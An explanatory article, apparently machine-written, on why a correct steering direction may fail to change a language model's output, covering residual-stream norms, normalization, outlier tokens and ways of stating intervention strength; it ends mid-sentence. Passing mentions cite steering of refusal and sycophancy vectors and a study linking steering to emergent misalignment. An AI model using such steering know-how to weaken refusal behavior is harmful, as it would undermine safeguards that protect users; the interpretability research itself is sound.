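# Why a correct intervention direction can be too weak to change a language model's behavior

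## Directions, vectors and what it takes to change an output

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers use activation intervention to find out what the model uses to make its predictions. They stop the computation partway, change some of the intermediate numbers (the activations), let the rest of the computation run, and compare the output with that of the unmodified model. The same operation is called steering when the aim is to control the model rather than study it. Most of these interventions change the activations along a direction, a fixed line in the space of activations that researchers have linked to a property of the text, such as its sentiment or the truth of a statement in it.

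The result is fairly easy to interpret if the output changes in the expected way, but harder if the output stays the same. The direction may have nothing to do with the behavior, or it may be the right direction but the change along it was too small. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes the vector that the researcher has changed.

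### The residual stream and its normalization

At every token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, with a few thousand coordinates in a mid-sized model. Each layer has two components: an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both read the stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

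h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. Later terms in the sum don't overwrite earlier ones, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 stays in the stream to the end unless a later component cancels it.

Before a component reads the stream, a normalization layer rescales it. Barez and colleagues leave this step out of the sum to keep the notation simple, reasoning that for a fixed input it mostly multiplies every contribution by the same number. Anyone choosing the strength of an intervention has to include it, because that number determines how much of the added vector reaches the next component.

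Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, three widely studied families of open models, all use a version called RMSNorm. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, give it as

norm(h) = (h / RMS(h)) ⊙ g, with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

where d is the number of coordinates, g is a learned list of gains, one per coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. RMS(h) is just the norm of h (its Euclidean length, ‖h‖) divided by √d. So h / RMS(h) has length √d whatever the length of h was: the division discards the length and keeps the direction. The gains then stretch some coordinates and shrink others, by the same factors every time. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates first and adds a learned constant at the end. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, cover both versions with one formula, norm(h)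 = (g ⊙ Ph) / σ(h) + b, in which σ(h) is the measured scale and P does the subtraction for LayerNorm and nothing for RMSNorm.

After the last layer the model normalizes the stream once more and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, and for token t it comes to

z_t = (r_t · h) / σ(h) + constant

where r_t is a fixed readout vector for that token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: p_t is exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. The same rise in a logit buys much more probability for a token already in contention than for an unlikely one. With the other logits held still, adding 1 lifts a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, and a probability of 0.001 to only 0.0027. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, saw this limit at work in real interventions. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5%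 of the probability that their interventions added went to tokens that had ranked in the top 2.5% beforehand.

### Finding a direction and moving along it

Many of the directions in use come from one of two methods. Difference in means averages the activations at a chosen layer over texts with a property and over texts without it, then subtracts the second average from the first to get v = μ₊ − μ₋. A linear probe is a classifier of the form w · h + b, trained to predict the property from the activation h, and its weights w give the direction. Dividing either vector by its length gives a unit vector u, which specifies the direction of an intervention but not its size.

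The first intervention is addition, in the form that Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze:

h' = h + αv

The coefficient α scales the steering vector v, so the push has length |α|‖v‖. Readers learn very little from a reported coefficient of 5 unless they also know the lengths of v and the stream. A later section compares better ways to state strength.

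Deletion takes a component out:

h' = h − (h · u)u

The dot product h · u is the amount of h that lies along u, and the formula subtracts that amount. This leaves no component along u, because h' · u = h · u − (h · u)(u · u) = 0 when u is a unit vector (u · u = 1). It is easy to forget to normalize u in code. If u has length 2, the formula subtracts four times the component, which leaves the stream with three times the original amount in the opposite direction.

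Deleting a unit direction u from an activation h changes the activation by |h · u|, which may be tiny, and there is no coefficient to scale the change. Adding a component tests whether more of it is enough to produce a behavior, while deleting it tests whether the behavior depends on what is already present.

Because a normalization layer follows, Vu and Nguyen treat addition and deletion as rotations. Addition rotates the stream toward v by less than 180 degrees, while deletion rotates it until it is perpendicular to u.

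### How far a push turns the stream

Adding a vector of norm 2 at right angles to a stream of norm 100 gives a sum of norm √(100² + 2²), or about 100.02, by Pythagoras. The sum points arctan(2/100), or about 1.1 degrees, away from the original stream. The table adds two more cases. Its last column gives the component along the added vector after the stream is rescaled to length 1. This component was zero before the addition.

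| Norm of stream | Norm of added vector | Norm of sum | Turn | Component along added vector, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 100.02 | 1.1° | 0.020 |
| 100 | 20 | 101.98 | 11.3° | 0.196 |
| 20 | 2 | 20.10 | 5.7° | 0.100 |

The last column approximates what the next component receives. The same vector of norm 2 contributes five times as much in the small stream as in the large one. Since the stream's norm tends to grow with depth, a coefficient that works at an early layer can be too weak at a later one, even when the direction is correct.

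The normalization layer removes the change in length, so the next component receives mainly the change in direction, which the layer's gains can make somewhat larger or smaller. In the second row, the stream grows by 2%, and the layer divides that growth out. If the added vector points exactly along the stream, then under RMSNorm the next component receives the same input as before, however large the vector is.

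The direction of the residual stream matters most, but its length also matters because layers add their outputs to the unnormalized stream, and a longer stream is harder for later layers to turn. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested direction and length separately on seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations rescaled to unit length did about as well as probes trained on raw ones, while probes given only the length stayed near chance, so the concepts were encoded in the direction. Length mainly affected how well the model could still write. When they fixed a large turn toward the concept and lengthened the stream by 20%, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) fell by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target behaviors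 moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

According to the same study, tokens differ in norm and in how far they already point along v, so the same coefficient turns them by different amounts.

### Three senses in which a direction can be correct

People who call a direction correct may mean that it separates examples that have a property from those that don't, that a probe can read the property along the direction, or that moving activations along the direction changes the model's output. Each claim needs different evidence.

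Separation is the easiest requirement for a direction to meet. It means that activations with the property lie further along the direction, on average, than activations without it. A direction computed as a difference in means always separates the examples used to compute it, whatever they were. Even if a single set of texts is split at random, the two halves will have slightly different means, and the difference between them will "separate" the halves.

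Readability also requires a probe to predict the property from activations outside its training data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. Weak decodability means that the probe works on new examples of the same kind. Strong decodability means that it still works, without retraining, when the experimenter alters the input so that the true answer changes. Both differ from what the paper calls steerability, which means that shifting the activation along the probe's weights makes the model act as it would have on the altered input.

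The third claim, that moving along the direction changes the output, is too loose to be worth testing as stated, because nearly any vector will change the output if it is long enough. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the logits of a transformer steered at every position converge to values that depend on v and not on the prompt. The useful claim is that the output moves toward the property while the text is still coherent, and further than a random vector of the same length would move it. This claim applies to a particular place in the model and a particular context. In experiments on four model families and 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva found that a direction that promotes its concept in one context can suppress it in another.

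A direction that separates examples well, and that a probe can read, may still have no effect on the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a probe at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Every probe scored above 93%, but adding the difference in means at early layers did not change the probability of the target token. The vector was not rescaled, so its length varied by layer, and this result alone doesn't rule out that a longer vector would have worked. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found similar evidence by splitting a truth probe's direction into components and removing them in groups. Removing components that only the probe relied on flipped about 6% of a model's true-or-false answers. Removing those to which the model's output was also sensitive flipped up to 27%, and removing random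 components flipped 1%.

A model can also use a property that probes barely detect, so a weak probe result doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found activations in the middle layers that influenced the answer even though probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well from the same image regions, but swapping those activations had no influence on the answer.

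Searching for directions is still useful. Shafran and Geva found that, for steps of equal length, the output responded about 90% more strongly along difference-in-means directions than along random ones, and about 38% more strongly along probe directions. These are averages, so individual directions can still have very little effect. In their survey, Barez and colleagues count a structure as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

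### Four explanations of a null result

When a probe reads a property perfectly but steering along its direction changes nothing, the push may have been too small. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an experiment in which the probe's accuracy was 1.000, but adding the direction at coefficients from 5 to 40 produced no ordered response. The largest push was only 8.6% of the residual stream's median norm, which turns the stream by at most five degrees if the two are at right angles. Murphy and Brostow used a much larger push. For each word, they computed the direction that raises its logit fastest and added a vector as long as the stream's median norm, which at right angles means a turn of 45 degrees. Halfway through the network, this made the chosen word the top candidate out of 1,500 for at least 92% of words in 18 of 19 models. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison,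 and Murphy and Brostow pushed at nearly every position while the other experiment pushed at one, but a null result at five degrees is still little evidence of what would happen at 45.

A push of adequate size can also lose its effect before it reaches the output, because later layers may write contributions that oppose or outweigh it. Shafran and Geva measured how strongly the output of four models responds to steps away from a given activation. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of some 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and steps outside them had little effect. These directions vary with the context, so a push that changes the output on one prompt may have little effect on another. Because they measured the response at the output, their result does not show where in the model a push loses its effect.

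An intervention may also fail because the model does not use the direction at the layer being changed. The model can carry information at a layer where no later computation uses it, or use the same information at another layer. Billa tried to turn Gemma-2-2B's answers about London into answers about Paris. This worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the network, where many practitioners would have started. A null result like the one at layer 13 supports a conclusion only about the direction and layer tested.

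Finally, the measure may be too coarse to detect a real change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering can shift the probabilities of concept words but leave those words too rare to appear in sampled text. The probability of the token that went from 0.001 to 0.0027 nearly tripled, yet a hundred sampled answers would most likely not contain it either before or after the change. Several of these explanations can apply to one experiment. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the push was small, and the outcome was the share of truthful answers. The model gave no truthful answers without the intervention, so the test could have detected only a rise in that share.

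## Measuring the size of the residual stream

A researcher needs to know the norm of the residual stream before choosing a coefficient. The norm varies between layers, models and tokens, sometimes by a factor of several hundred within one prompt. The researcher can measure it just by running the model normally on texts like those in the planned experiment.

### What to record before intervening

The basic measurement is the norm ‖h‖ at every layer and token position, along with its spread. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, makes the spread comparable between layers whose norms differ.

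The same runs give the projection h · u of each activation onto the unit direction u. The mean projection shows how much deleting the direction would normally remove, and the standard deviation shows how much the activations vary along u. Suppose the stream has norm 100 and the projections have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A push of length 10 is only 10% of the stream's norm, but it moves an activation five standard deviations along u, probably further than any ordinary text would. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 steering method that edits the outputs of individual attention heads, multiplies its coefficient by this standard deviation, as *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) explains.

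Projections onto random directions provide a baseline for projections onto the intervention direction u. For a residual stream vector h and a random unit vector r in d dimensions, (h · r)² averages ‖h‖²/d, so a typical projection has a magnitude of about ‖h‖/√d. If ‖h‖ is 100 and d is 4,096, that is about 1.6. If the projections onto u vary no more than those onto random vectors, the model may hardly use that direction.

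Probe training can accidentally produce a direction along which activations vary little. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, then divide the probe's weights by the same standard deviations to convert them back. The second division inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared probe directions with random ones at the same layer. Most probe directions carried tens of times the energy (squared projection) of a random direction, but on one task in a pretrained Mamba model, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, the ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Jiang draws no conclusions from deleting a single direction when this ratio is below three.

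### Growth with depth

In 2023, researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, and plotted the norm of the residual stream after every layer. The points fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the norm grew roughly exponentially. It grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in all. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth, although the norm fell in the later layers of some EleutherAI models.

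Some growth follows from the geometry of addition. When a component adds its output f to the stream h, the new length satisfies

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h · f) + ‖f‖²

so the norm rises unless f points against h strongly enough to outweigh the last term. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same point: unless layers systematically write against the stream, addition alone pushes the norm up. The rate depends on the angle. An output at right angles to the stream has to be 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, while an output pointing along the stream needs to be only 4.5% as long. The outputs in GPT-2-XL were too short for right-angle addition to account for the growth, so they must have pointed partly along the stream.

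Normalization removes the stream's size from every component's input, so it is less obvious how the components' outputs grow with the stream. The 2023 researchers concluded that a large part of the growth is built into the weights. The attention weight matrices grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the researchers fed random vectors of a fixed size into the MLPs, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 also grew at about the rate seen with real activations. However, the random vectors produced much larger MLP outputs than real activations did, and the researchers said they did not fully understand the mechanism.

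They also suggested why training might favor growth. To erase an old feature, a layer would have to write its exact negative, but normalization removes the original scale from the layer's input. Writing new information at a slightly larger scale is easier and has a similar effect, because the old information becomes a smaller part of what later layers read. This explanation is a conjecture. The falling norms in the EleutherAI models suggest that some models can cancel earlier contributions, perhaps because the scale is predictable enough to be built into the weights.

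If the residual stream's norm grows by 5% per layer, a norm of 100 becomes 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about 432, after 30 layers. An intervention vector of norm 5 is 5% of the stream's norm at the start and about 1.2% after 30 layers. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, adding it turns the stream by 2.9 degrees at the start and 0.7 degrees after 30 layers. To keep the ratio at 5% at the later layer, the researcher would need a vector of norm 21.6.

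The same numbers apply to a vector added at the first layer and left in the stream. Thirty layers later it makes up 1.2% of the stream, if nothing has amplified or cancelled it. But the layers in between read it when it made up a larger share of the stream, and they may have written outputs in response. The vector can still affect late layers through those outputs, even when its direct contribution has become negligible.

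### The effective layer horizon

If the contributions of much earlier layers fade, a late layer might work without them. The effective layer horizon is the smallest number k for which the model behaves much as before when every layer reads only the outputs of the previous k layers.

An experiment on GPT-2-XL tested whether such a horizon exists. The experimenter rebuilt the input to each component from only recent outputs and measured the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. The loss was nearly 9 with the shortest horizons, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. It fell as the horizon lengthened, most steeply between 10 and 25. GPT-2-small, with 12 layers, seemed too small to show the effect.

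This curve is hard to interpret because a horizon of 25 changes nothing for the first 25 layers, whose input contains nothing older than that. More than half of the network then runs normally, so the loss would improve as the horizon grows even if old contributions mattered as much as recent ones. One remedy is to restrict only the later layers, such as those from layer 20 on when testing horizons up to 20. Even a clean result would be weak evidence about a single steering vector, since the experiment removes everything older than the horizon at once. It does give a reason to expect that a vector directly influences only a limited number of layers after it is added.

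### Norms in newer models

GPT-2-XL's growth rate does not predict the rate in other models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the mean norm at five layers in each of three models, stopping before the final layers. Over those layers, the norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each measured layer, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times as large as in Llama. A vector with 10% of the norm of Llama's residual stream would therefore have only 0.5% to 2.1% of the norm of the stream in GPT-J or Pythia.

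Model size within a family doesn't predict the residual stream's norm any better. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the norm neither rises nor falls steadily with size across the Qwen3 models. Their difference-in-means vectors also varied in length. When added at a coefficient of 1, a vector had between 12% and 27% of the stream's norm, depending on the model.

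Model designers also choose architectures that limit growth. In the usual design, called Pre-LN, each component normalizes only its input. Gemma 2 also normalizes each component's output before adding it to the stream. *Peri-LN* (2025) analyzes this design. OLMo 2 normalizes the output instead of the input. The output of RMSNorm can be no longer than √d times the largest gain, so n components can add at most n times that length. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the magnitude of the activations grows at most linearly with depth under output normalization, but has no such limit under Pre-LN.

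The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes further and divides the summed outputs by the square root of their number. If x_n is the stream after n components and f_n is the latest output, this amounts to

x_n = √((n − 1)/n) · x_{n−1} + f_n/√n

The rule keeps the norm roughly constant when the outputs are equally long and at right angles to one another, but it also shrinks whatever is already in the stream. A vector added after component m retains only √(m/n) of its length after component n, so one added after the 10th component has a third of its original length after the 90th. In an ordinary stream made of the same outputs, the vector would keep its length while the norm grew as √n, so its length relative to the norm would fall by the same factor. So a constant norm doesn't show that a vector added early keeps its relative strength.

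### Variation between tokens

A layer's typical norm is useful only if most tokens have norms close to it. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the coefficient of variation on ten collections of text, including news, code, stories and scientific papers. The table gives their averages three-quarters of the way through each network, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
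|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6% | 15% | 365% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 90% | 126% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 13% | 140% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 16% | 150% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8% | 14% | 221% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 11% | 479% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 21% | 100% |

At the last prompt token, the norm of the residual stream varies little across prompts in Llama and Qwen. Its standard deviation is 8% of the mean, so a vector whose norm is 10% of the mean is 10.9% of the norm at a token one standard deviation below the mean and 9.3% at a token one above. In Gemma-2-9B the corresponding figures are about 21% and 6.5%, so with a single coefficient, the vector is more than three times as large relative to the residual stream for some prompts as for others. The spread in Gemma also depends on the text, from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific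 papers.

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that Gemma's spread comes from its output normalization, but they tested only one Gemma model. The theorem above doesn't settle this, because tokens can differ widely without exceeding its limit on growth. Removing the output normalization and measuring the spread would be more informative. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) ran a similar experiment. They briefly trained small Gemma 3 models from scratch, with and without this normalization, but they measured the first token's norm relative to the rest. This ratio peaked at about 1.5 with output normalization and 5.5 without. The normalization restrained one kind of outlier in that setting, but this doesn't explain the wide variation at Gemma's last prompt token.

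If a model normalizes an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, a researcher should account for this when choosing where to add a vector. The normalization layer rescales the sum of the MLP's output and any vector added to it, so the vector's contribution to the stream has a different length from the one intended. Adding the vector directly to the stream avoids this.

The table also shows why the measurement has to cover the tokens that the intervention will change. The very large figures for all prompt tokens come mostly from a few positions at the start. For steering during generation, the relevant figures are those for generated tokens, whose norms hardly vary by position in the instruction-tuned models.

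### Outlier tokens

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates take very large values. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median for its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence qualified, always in the same two coordinates. These massive activations appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30, so they do not result from the gradual growth described above. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to a single layer, mainly to its feed-forward network.

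One coordinate of 2,622 gives its token a norm of at least 2,622, whatever the other coordinates are. The token is usually the first in the text. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) shows high-norm tokens, especially the initial one, in every LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.1, LLaMA 3.2, Phi-3 and Qwen2 model it displays. The size of the outlier varies greatly. Gahtan and colleagues recorded the peak ratio of the first token's norm to that of other tokens in 16 models:

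| Model or family | Peak first-token ratio |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 |
| Pythia (five sizes) | 10 to 42 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 (five sizes) | 3.4 to 5.7 |
| OLMo-2 (three sizes) | 1.5 to 2.7 |

A single token with a very large norm can inflate the mean. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which 99 have norm 10 and the first has norm 3,100, the ratio at Llama's peak. The mean norm is 40.9 and the median is 10. A researcher who sets the push at 10% of the mean adds a vector of norm 4.1, which is 41% of the stream's norm at every ordinary token. The text may well become incoherent, and the researcher will blame the direction instead of the strength of the push. A researcher who calculates the strength after the experiment by dividing by the mean will report 10% and may attribute a null result to a weak push, even though the push was strong. The error also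 changes with the length of the prompt, since the mean drops to 13.1 with 1,000 tokens.

The median hardly changes in either case, and using it doesn't require knowing where the outliers are, so it is the better default for choosing a scale. Excluding positions is better when the experiment needs a mean or a standard deviation, or when it also uses projections onto u, since a huge token can dominate those too. But dropping the first token isn't always enough. Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, but LLaMA2-7B also had them at the first period or line break, and Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B had them at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". A plot of norm against position shows which tokens to leave out. Neither method helps with Gemma's last-token spread, for which recording the norm of each token is safer.

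The measured norms can also depend on whether the prompt includes the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) that many models expect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when this token was present. In Gemma 3, they still appeared without it but were much smaller. Norms measured without the token may not apply to an experiment that includes it.

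Editing these positions can also wreck the model's output for reasons unrelated to the concept under study, because the model needs the massive activations there as constants. When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing.

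### Reading and writing the same tensor

All of these measurements require the researcher to read the norm from the same tensor (array of activations) that the intervention will change. Software libraries do not guarantee this. Jiang defines the stream at block i as the vector immediately after that block and before any final normalization, and shows how two common architectures differ from this definition.

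A Mamba block returns its own output and the stream without that output as two separate tensors. The stream after the block is their sum, so saving only the second tensor gives the stream from one block earlier. Jiang measured the resulting error as the length of the difference between the saved stream and the true stream, divided by the length of the true stream. It was 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. Relative to the stream, even the smaller error is more than three times as large as the strongest push in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

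In GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, the usual option for saving hidden states returns the stream before each block, followed by the output of the final normalization layer. The last entry is therefore a normalized version of the stream that the last block produced. In a Pythia model with 768 coordinates, normalization gives every token's vector a length of √768, or about 28, before the layer applies its gains and constants. An intervention's strength relative to the stream can't be calculated from the last entry, because normalization has removed the stream's original length.

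An unusually narrow spread at the last layer can result from this mistake. Aparin and Gaintseva found the lowest variation after the last block in all seven of their models. That may be a real property of the models, but a normalized last entry would produce the same pattern.

Jiang's solution is to route every measurement and intervention through one piece of code. The code captures the stream after the block and, to intervene, computes what the block must return for the stream to take the intended value. Two quick tests can check such code in any model. Writing the captured tensor back unchanged should leave the logits the same, up to rounding. After a known vector is added, a second reading at the same point should differ from the first by that vector, in both length and direction.

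## Stating the strength of an intervention in comparable units

Interventions with the same coefficient can differ greatly in strength. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a coefficient of 5 added a vector whose norm was about 1.1% of the stream's median norm. At the same coefficient, the difference-in-means vectors that Wu and colleagues measured would have had norms between 60% and 135% of the stream's norm.

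The letter α doesn't always stand for a multiplier. In one method that *Steering Geometry* (2026) evaluates, α is the time for which a differential equation moves the activation, and in another it sets the strength of a rotation.

### Relative strength

The relative strength of an intervention is

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where r is the mean norm of the residual stream at that layer in the unmodified model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses this definition to compare interventions across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The numerator is the length of the vector that enters the stream, so η stays the same if someone doubles v and halves α. At η = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the typical stream.

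Researchers should state whether r is a median or a mean that excludes outlier tokens. They should also state whether they added or subtracted the vector, because η has no sign.

### Conventions in use

Researchers set the length of the added vector in at least six ways. The same length can usually be expressed in any of them, but they differ in what stays constant when the researcher moves to another layer, model or direction.

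The simplest convention is to add α(μ₊ − μ₋) without rescaling it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) did this when training models to detect injected vectors, so that the data would determine each vector's length. A coefficient of 1 then moves the average activation without the property to the average activation with it. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how fear-related vectors affect hazard judgments in a vision-language model, uses raw vectors for this reason. In the three layers studied, the vectors have norms of 33 to 59 and the stream has mean norms of about 244 to 391, so a coefficient of 1 corresponds to an η of roughly 0.15. The paper rejects scaling by the stream's norm because one unit would be about seven times as long as the contrast in the data and would produce degenerate text. But this objection applies only to a coefficient of 1 on that scale, since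 a coefficient of 0.15 would give roughly the same intervention as the raw vector.

The length of a raw vector also depends on sample size. With n examples in each class, the expected squared length of the measured difference is D² + 2s²/n, where D is the true distance between the class means and s² is the average squared distance of an activation from its class mean. Suppose D is 10 and s is 50. With 2,500 examples per class, the measured vector is about 10.1 long. With 25, it is about 17 long, and two-thirds of its squared length is sampling noise. The same coefficient therefore adds a longer vector when the sample is smaller, without adding more of the concept.

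Raw coefficients can also distort comparisons between models. Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using raw vectors with a fixed coefficient at a fixed layer. The probability of the target's first token rose more in larger models, which suggested that steerability emerged with scale. They then expressed strength as a fraction of the stream's norm, and chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts before testing on another. The effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, but this trend was no longer significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The choice of outcome also mattered. When the outcome was the target's advantage over a control concept, even raw coefficients at a fixed layer showed no significant trend.

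A second convention gives the vector the typical length of an activation, then multiplies it by a fraction c. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses

h' = h + c · a · v/‖v‖

where a is the average norm of activations from texts without the property. Here c is the same as η, provided those texts are typical. However, the study chose its weak, intermediate and strong values of c separately for each combination of model and layer, so "strong" can stand for different values of η in different results.

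Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used a similar-looking formula but rescaled vectors for behaviors such as backtracking to the norm of the average activation. This norm can be much smaller than the average norm of the activations, because activations that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Suppose every activation has norm 100 and consists of a shared part of norm 60 and a perpendicular part of norm 80 that averages to zero across tokens. The average activation then has norm 60, so a coefficient of 1 gives an η of 0.6 instead of 1.

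Raj instead rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length. For seven behaviors b, including sycophancy and refusal,

ṽ_b = m · v_b/‖v_b‖, with m = the average of ‖v_b‖ over the seven

At any one layer, the same α adds equally long vectors for sycophancy and refusal, so their lengths can't explain a difference in effect. But m and r change between layers and models, so Raj reports η = |α|m/r alongside α. Adding an eighth behavior with a very long vector would also change m, and with it the length of the vector that a given α adds for the other seven.

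Matching norms this way helps when comparing methods of finding a direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds an alternative vector from the main directions in which activation differences vary, and scales it to the length of the difference in means. Fonseca Rivera and Africa rescaled vectors from ten other extraction methods to the average length of their difference-in-means vectors. Their trained detector caught 91% of the vectors from logistic-regression probes, 1% of those from the first principal component and none of the random ones. Because the lengths matched, the differences in detection rate must come from the vectors' directions.

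A norm-matched control applies the same idea to a single steering vector. The researcher checks whether a random vector of the same length has the same effect. Vectors of equal length can still cause unequal disturbances, because a random vector is almost at right angles to the residual stream and a steering vector may not be. Raj therefore also uses controls matched by KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

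The fourth convention scales the push separately for each token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use

h' = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

and try values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the same grid for three models and four kinds of vector. Every token receives a push of exactly α times its own norm. This suits a model such as Gemma-2-9B, whose norms vary widely between prompts, but it also means a much stronger intervention on outliers. At α = 0.1, a first token of norm 3,100 receives a vector of norm 310 and, if the vector is at right angles to it, turns by 5.7 degrees like any other token. A fixed vector of norm 1, which has the same relative strength for ordinary tokens of norm 10, would barely turn it. If the model relies on that token's massive activations, the researcher should leave the token unsteered.

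The fifth convention, from inference-time intervention, adds ασu, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations' projections onto u. In the residual stream, this corresponds to η = |α|σ/r. If the activations hardly vary along u, a large α can still give a weak intervention. For example, with σ = 0.5 and r = 100, adding ten standard deviations gives an η of only 0.05. The original method intervenes on the outputs of attention heads, which the model multiplies by a weight matrix before adding them to the stream, so ασ is not the length of the vector that reaches the stream.

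In their analysis of detection, Fonseca Rivera and Africa use a more general measure, α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It equals α‖v‖/σ when variation along v is uncorrelated with variation in other directions, and is larger otherwise. It measures how far a push stands out from ordinary variation, which may differ from how much the push changes behavior.

Finally, a researcher can specify a target angle for the activation. Vu and Nguyen take the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane, rotate it to an angle θ from the feature direction and leave the rest alone. θ is therefore the angle of the part in the plane, not of the whole activation. If that part has 20% of the activation's norm, rotating it to 0 degrees gives the whole activation a cosine of 0.2 with the feature direction, or an angle of about 78 degrees.

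Aparin and Gaintseva set the cosine of the whole activation instead, but this still doesn't specify how far each token's activation turns. With a target of 0.2, an activation that starts at 0.15 turns by about 3 degrees, while one that starts at −0.15 turns by about 20.

### Converting between conventions

In this example, a token's activation has norm 100, the mean norm at its layer, and no component along u. The raw difference in means has norm 15, and the steering vectors at that layer have an average norm of 12. The average activation vector has norm 60, and the projections onto u have a standard deviation of 4. The table gives the coefficient each convention needs to produce a vector of norm 20, and the relative strength that results from a coefficient of 5.

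| Convention | Norm of added vector | Coefficient for η = 0.2 | η at a coefficient of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit direction | α | 20 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation along u | 4α | 5 | 0.20 |
| Average vector norm in the layer | 12α | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| Raw difference in means | 15α | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Norm of the average activation | 60α | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Average norm of activations | 100α | 0.2 | 5.0 |
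| Token's own norm | 100α | 0.2 | 5.0 |

Two interventions with a coefficient of 5 can therefore differ in strength by a factor of 100, even in the same model, at the same layer and along the same direction.

Converting to an angle also requires the cosine c between the activation and u before the intervention. Here η refers to the token's own norm. After a push toward u, the new cosine is

γ = (c + η) / √(1 + 2cη + η²)

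When c is zero, this simplifies to η/√(1 + η²), so η = 0.2 gives a cosine of about 0.196. Solving for η gives the rule that Aparin and Gaintseva use to choose a separate coefficient for each token:

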